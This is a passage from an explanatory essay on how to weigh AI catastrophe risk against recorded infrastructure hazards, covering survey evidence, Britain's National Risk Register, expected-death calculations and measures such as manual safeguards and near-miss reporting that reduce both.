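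This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because the experiments measured opinions after a single exposure. Participants came from a paid survey site and did not represent the population. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The critics' complaint is partly about money and laws, which the experiments did not measure.

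Warning of extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. But public opinion is a poor guide to the size of a risk, so this result is more useful for planning campaigns than for ranking hazards.

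### National risk registers

Governments also rank hazards when they decide which emergencies to prepare for. Britain's National Risk Register of January 2025 places sudden events, including transport and pipeline accidents, on a matrix of likelihood and impact. It treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that may make other emergencies worse, and leaves such risks off the matrix. The register therefore doesn't rank AI against transport and pipeline accidents.

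Adding AI catastrophe to the matrix wouldn't help much. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 per cent, and the highest impact band begins at about 1,000 deaths. An explosion that killed 2,000 people would therefore get the same impact score as the extinction of humanity, which is the loss of information that Cox described. Registers like this help hospitals, councils and emergency services prepare, and none of those services can prepare for extinction. The absence of an AI hazard from the matrix therefore doesn't mean that officials judged it unimportant.

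According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords thought that fears of AI threatening human existence were exaggerated and should not distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It considered catastrophe less likely, but did not rule it out.

### Measures that reduce both

A measure that helps with both hazards can be the best choice even if it is not the best for either. In the illustration, $100 million spent on the recorded hazard alone prevented five deaths a year. Suppose the same sum could instead prevent three of those deaths and also reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 per cent. If that chance is six in a billion, the reduction would prevent another 2.5 expected deaths, for a total of 5.5.

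The best candidates for funding include safeguards that work without the computer, like the mechanical valves at San Bruno, and regular practice in running a plant by hand. Both are useful even if the risk of AI catastrophe turns out to be zero, so people don't have to agree on the probability before deciding to pay for them.

Compulsory reporting of near misses would also help with both, particularly if companies had to report exposure as well. Anthropic's count of its test runs was a start, but investigators would also need to know how long each agent worked and what it could access. They could then calculate rates, which would make the first column of the illustration's table less of a guess.

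Some measures reduce one hazard and increase another. Positive train control guards against an engineer who misses a red signal, but it adds radio links and software that an attacker could interfere with. The Federal Railroad Administration's rule includes security requirements for this reason. Attackers in Poland stopped trains with false commands, so a railroad that installs automatic braking should weigh its benefits against the risk that it gives attackers new ways to stop trains.
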